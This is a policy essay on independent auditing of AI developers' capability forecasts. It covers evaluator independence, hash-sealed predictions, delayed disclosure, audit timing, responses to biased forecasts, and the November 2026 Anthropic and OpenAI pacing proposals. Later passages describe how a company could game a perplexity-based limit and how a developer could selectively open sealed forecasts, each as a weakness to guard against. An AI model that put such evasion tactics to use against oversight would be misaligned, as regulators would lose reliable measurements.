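Under Anthropic's policy, the company picks outside reviewers with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers consider whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how to reduce the risk. Anthropic calls this an experiment because there are "no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice".

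METR publicly told Anthropic that part of a Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, which shows that an outside reviewer can be blunt. But METR could criticise that argument because the report included it. A reviewer who sees only the finished report can't notice a forecast that the company left out. Thirty days is plenty of time to check a list of old predictions if the reviewer already has the originals, but probably not enough to search for them.

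An evaluator with inside access can look for the missing predictions. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Two audits of that size a year at each of five developers would take about five person-years, which companies of this size could easily afford. It may be harder to find five people with the right skills and no stake in the outcome.

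If a developer pays its evaluator directly, the evaluator has a reason to keep the developer happy. An unpaid evaluator avoids this but depends on donors, and nobody can oblige it to return every six months. A levy like New York's would be better, with every large developer paying into a common fund and someone other than the developers choosing the evaluator. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, evaluators who have seen forecasts of its unreleased models may have inside information, so they should not trade those shares.

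The evaluator also needs a right to return, since a company that dislikes one report can refuse the next visit. The European code comes close to granting such a right for tests of released models, but nobody has a comparable right to see internal forecasts. Under the code, developers must usually give independent evaluators access, and they can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

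A public body can demand documents, but it may be the least free to discuss them publicly. New York exempts developers' reports on internal risks from its freedom of information law. From 2028 the state's new office will publish a yearly report that anonymises and aggregates information about safety incidents, so readers won't learn which company misjudged what. Governments also buy AI models and want their own country's companies to succeed, which gives officials a reason to be lenient.

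Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for laws that would make frontier developers test their models, publish the findings and submit the models to independent evaluation. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. Anthropic (2026) adds that it may make sense to introduce a threshold based on capabilities, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. An independent evaluator would learn what a model can do now, and would need only the company's dated forecasts to check whether the company had predicted this.

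Because the four designs have different weaknesses, it makes sense to divide the work. The developer's staff are best placed to explain an error, an inside evaluator to choose the predictions and grade them, and a public body to keep the original predictions and guarantee that the evaluator can return.

### Keeping secrets from rivals

Companies' main objection to publishing forecasts is that the details could help rivals go faster. The risk depends on the detail. A forecast of loss for a stated amount of computing power reveals how efficient a company's training methods are. A forecast that a model will score 70% on a programming test by June reveals the company's schedule, but this is sensitive only until the model comes out and rivals can run the test themselves. The forecasting method may stay valuable for longer. An auditor can therefore treat these details separately, and the forecast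 error is usually the least sensitive.

OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves judged that some of this can be public, since both have now published records of their models' pretraining loss.

A company can prove that it made a prediction without revealing it. It runs the text through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters called a fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from the fingerprint or find another text that produces the same one. When the company later releases the prediction, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The company has to add a long random string to the end of the text before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival who guessed that the text was just a whole-number percentage could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possibilities and find the match.

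A developer that seals its forecasts can still choose which ones to reveal. It could seal forecasts of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for the same test and open only the closest one. For any result between 45% and 95%, its published error would be at most 5 percentage points. The auditor should therefore number every sealed forecast, require the developer to open all of them on a set date, and count any left unopened as a failure.

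At least one outsider should also read the text before it is sealed, to check that the wording can be graded. If that person keeps a copy, it becomes a target for thieves, and a simple website error can expose it, as happened with the early release of the OBR's budget forecast. The outsider can avoid these risks by keeping only the fingerprint of the approved text, but the auditor then depends on the company to preserve the text itself.

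The oldest solution is to release forecasts after a delay. The Federal Reserve publishes its staff's forecasts after about five years, and economists have used them to find biases that lasted for decades. On the same schedule, OpenAI's forecasts from December 2021, almost a year before it launched ChatGPT, would become public in December 2026. They would interest historians and help researchers study how forecasters think. But the forecasts would be useless for deciding how much to trust OpenAI's forecast for 2027, because the models, the methods and many of the staff have changed.

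After a six-month delay, the results would be old but still relevant. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.5 months, models' time horizons grow about 3.3-fold in six months, and the same people would probably still be making the forecasts. A reasonable rule would be to publish a forecast of a model's abilities when the model is released, or six months after the result is known if the company doesn't release the model. If progress speeds up further, six months may also be too long.

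If even that is too soon, the auditor can publish how far a prediction missed without publishing the predicted or actual values. Suppose a developer predicted a loss between 1.50 and 1.54 for an unreleased model and the result was 1.55. The auditor could write that the model did slightly worse than predicted and missed the range by a quarter of its width. This would show readers how good the forecast was without revealing the loss or the computing power to rivals. The auditor could also say how many of the year's predictions missed their ranges, and in which direction.

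Readers of such a summary have to trust its author, so it matters what they know about the omissions. Under California law, a developer that redacts a required document must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it as far as secrecy permits, and keep the original for five years. Under its own policy, Anthropic goes further and asks outside reviewers whether a redaction concerns anything they disagree with. In its assessment of four developers' internal agents, METR also told readers whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions.

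Another way to address the problem is to give a regulator full access, so that it can check the figures behind the summary. The EU's AI Office already receives unredacted reports, and developers must keep detailed documentation on a model for at least ten years after its release. A short public statement that officials had compared the summary with the original forecasts would be very useful, if they had time to make the comparison. Giving more people access also increases the risk of a leak, so the regulator should ask only for the predictions it intends to grade and leave the method with the company.

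### Fixed dates or each new model?

An audit tied to each release would come when test results arrive and developers already publish safety documents. But staff are busiest just before a release, and they will rush any work that could delay it. Some of the most serious risks may also come from models that the company uses internally and does not sell. Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November 2026. Audits triggered by releases would have stopped too, while research inside the company continued.

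Anthropic combines both approaches by publishing regular Risk Reports and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A retrospective audit could work similarly. The company would deposit predictions before each major training run, and every six months an evaluator would grade all those that had come due. The fixed date would keep a company from postponing the audit after a bad year, and staff could write it without delaying a product.

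Auditing twice a year is a compromise. If progress is twice as fast as before, six months brings as much change as a year used to. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but each would cover fewer new results.

### What should happen after a bad forecast?

Every large error deserves a published explanation, but a single error should not bring a penalty, because companies would then forecast as little as possible. Signatories of the European code recognise that the information they submit about future developments is "subject to change", so a forecast is not a promise, which is sensible. A penalty is fairer when a company fails to deposit a prediction or to open it on time, because that is entirely under its control. New York's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation may be too small to deter this, as it is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the companies covered.

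Repeated errors in one direction call for a stronger response. The EU requires governments to act when their economic forecasts show a significant bias over at least four years, which is far too slow for AI. An auditor can count forecasts instead of years. If errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, three forecasts in a row will all understate a danger one time in eight, and six in a row will do so one time in 64. Three could reasonably trigger an outside review, which does little harm if it proves unnecessary. Six would justify stricter safeguards. The auditor should count forecasts that missed for the same reason as a single error, because otherwise one surprise could trigger both the review and the stricter safeguards at once.

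The safeguards need not be a punishment, because they can follow from correcting a forecast for past errors. Suppose a developer's forecasts of its models' scores on hacking tests have been too low by 8 points on average, and its policy calls for stronger protection at 65%. If it forecasts 58% for the next model, it should plan for 66% and build the protection. This would put the code's remark about historical accuracy into practice. The correction should use only errors on the same kind of test. Otherwise, a company could lower its average error by filing inflated forecasts on harmless subjects.

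A developer that keeps overestimating danger should explain that too, but regulators have less reason to burden it further because it already bears the expense of unnecessary precautions.

### The November proposals to pace AI development

In November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made separate proposals for controlling the pace of AI development. Both proposals depend on someone measuring models reliably and predicting what the next ones will do.

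Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) opposes a general pause but outlines a law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A government that wants to block a dangerous training run must act before the model exists, so it must rely on a forecast, probably the developer's own. If the developer's past forecasts were within a few points of the results, officials can allow a run that is expected to finish just below a threshold, but the same forecast gives no reassurance if past ones were off by 20 points. Without a record of past errors, officials would have to guess how much margin to demand.

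The waiting period depends on whether a model is "much stronger" than its predecessor, and the answer can vary with the measure used. Anthropic's Model 2, for example, barely improved on Mythos 5 by a general capability index but did much better on a test of whether it could do the work of the company's researchers. A developer free to choose the measure could often avoid the wait. But a wait of two or three months would give an evaluator time to compare the developer's forecasts for the new model with outside tests before the model began work on its successor.

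Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that these limits change over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using Pachocki's measure, perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss.

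Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It changes smoothly, staff can measure it during training, and scaling laws predict it better than they predict almost anything else. A company would know roughly when a run would reach the limit and could stop it there.

Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but very different general capability. Two models on the same side of a perplexity limit could therefore pose very different dangers.

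He also argues that the measure is easy to game. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. It could, for instance, leave text resembling the test out of the training data, or flatten the model's probabilities so that it still ranked the same word first but with less confidence. The measured loss would rise while the model's answers hardly changed. An outside body with a secret test text and access to the training records could catch some of these tricks, but it would need to check every company for them.

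Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could stop increasing pretraining and use its computing power for later training, where large gains in ability barely affect the loss. The limit might then slow pretraining and speed up reinforcement learning, which is less predictable.

A better measure would combine loss with sealed tests of dangerous skills and research ability, although task scores are harder to forecast and tests become less useful with reuse. Setting any limit also requires judging what models just beyond it will be able to do and whether the safeguards will work. Developers could deposit those predictions before each step and have them graded before the next. A company could argue for a larger step if it had predicted the last two well, but would have to take smaller steps if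 it had been badly surprised.
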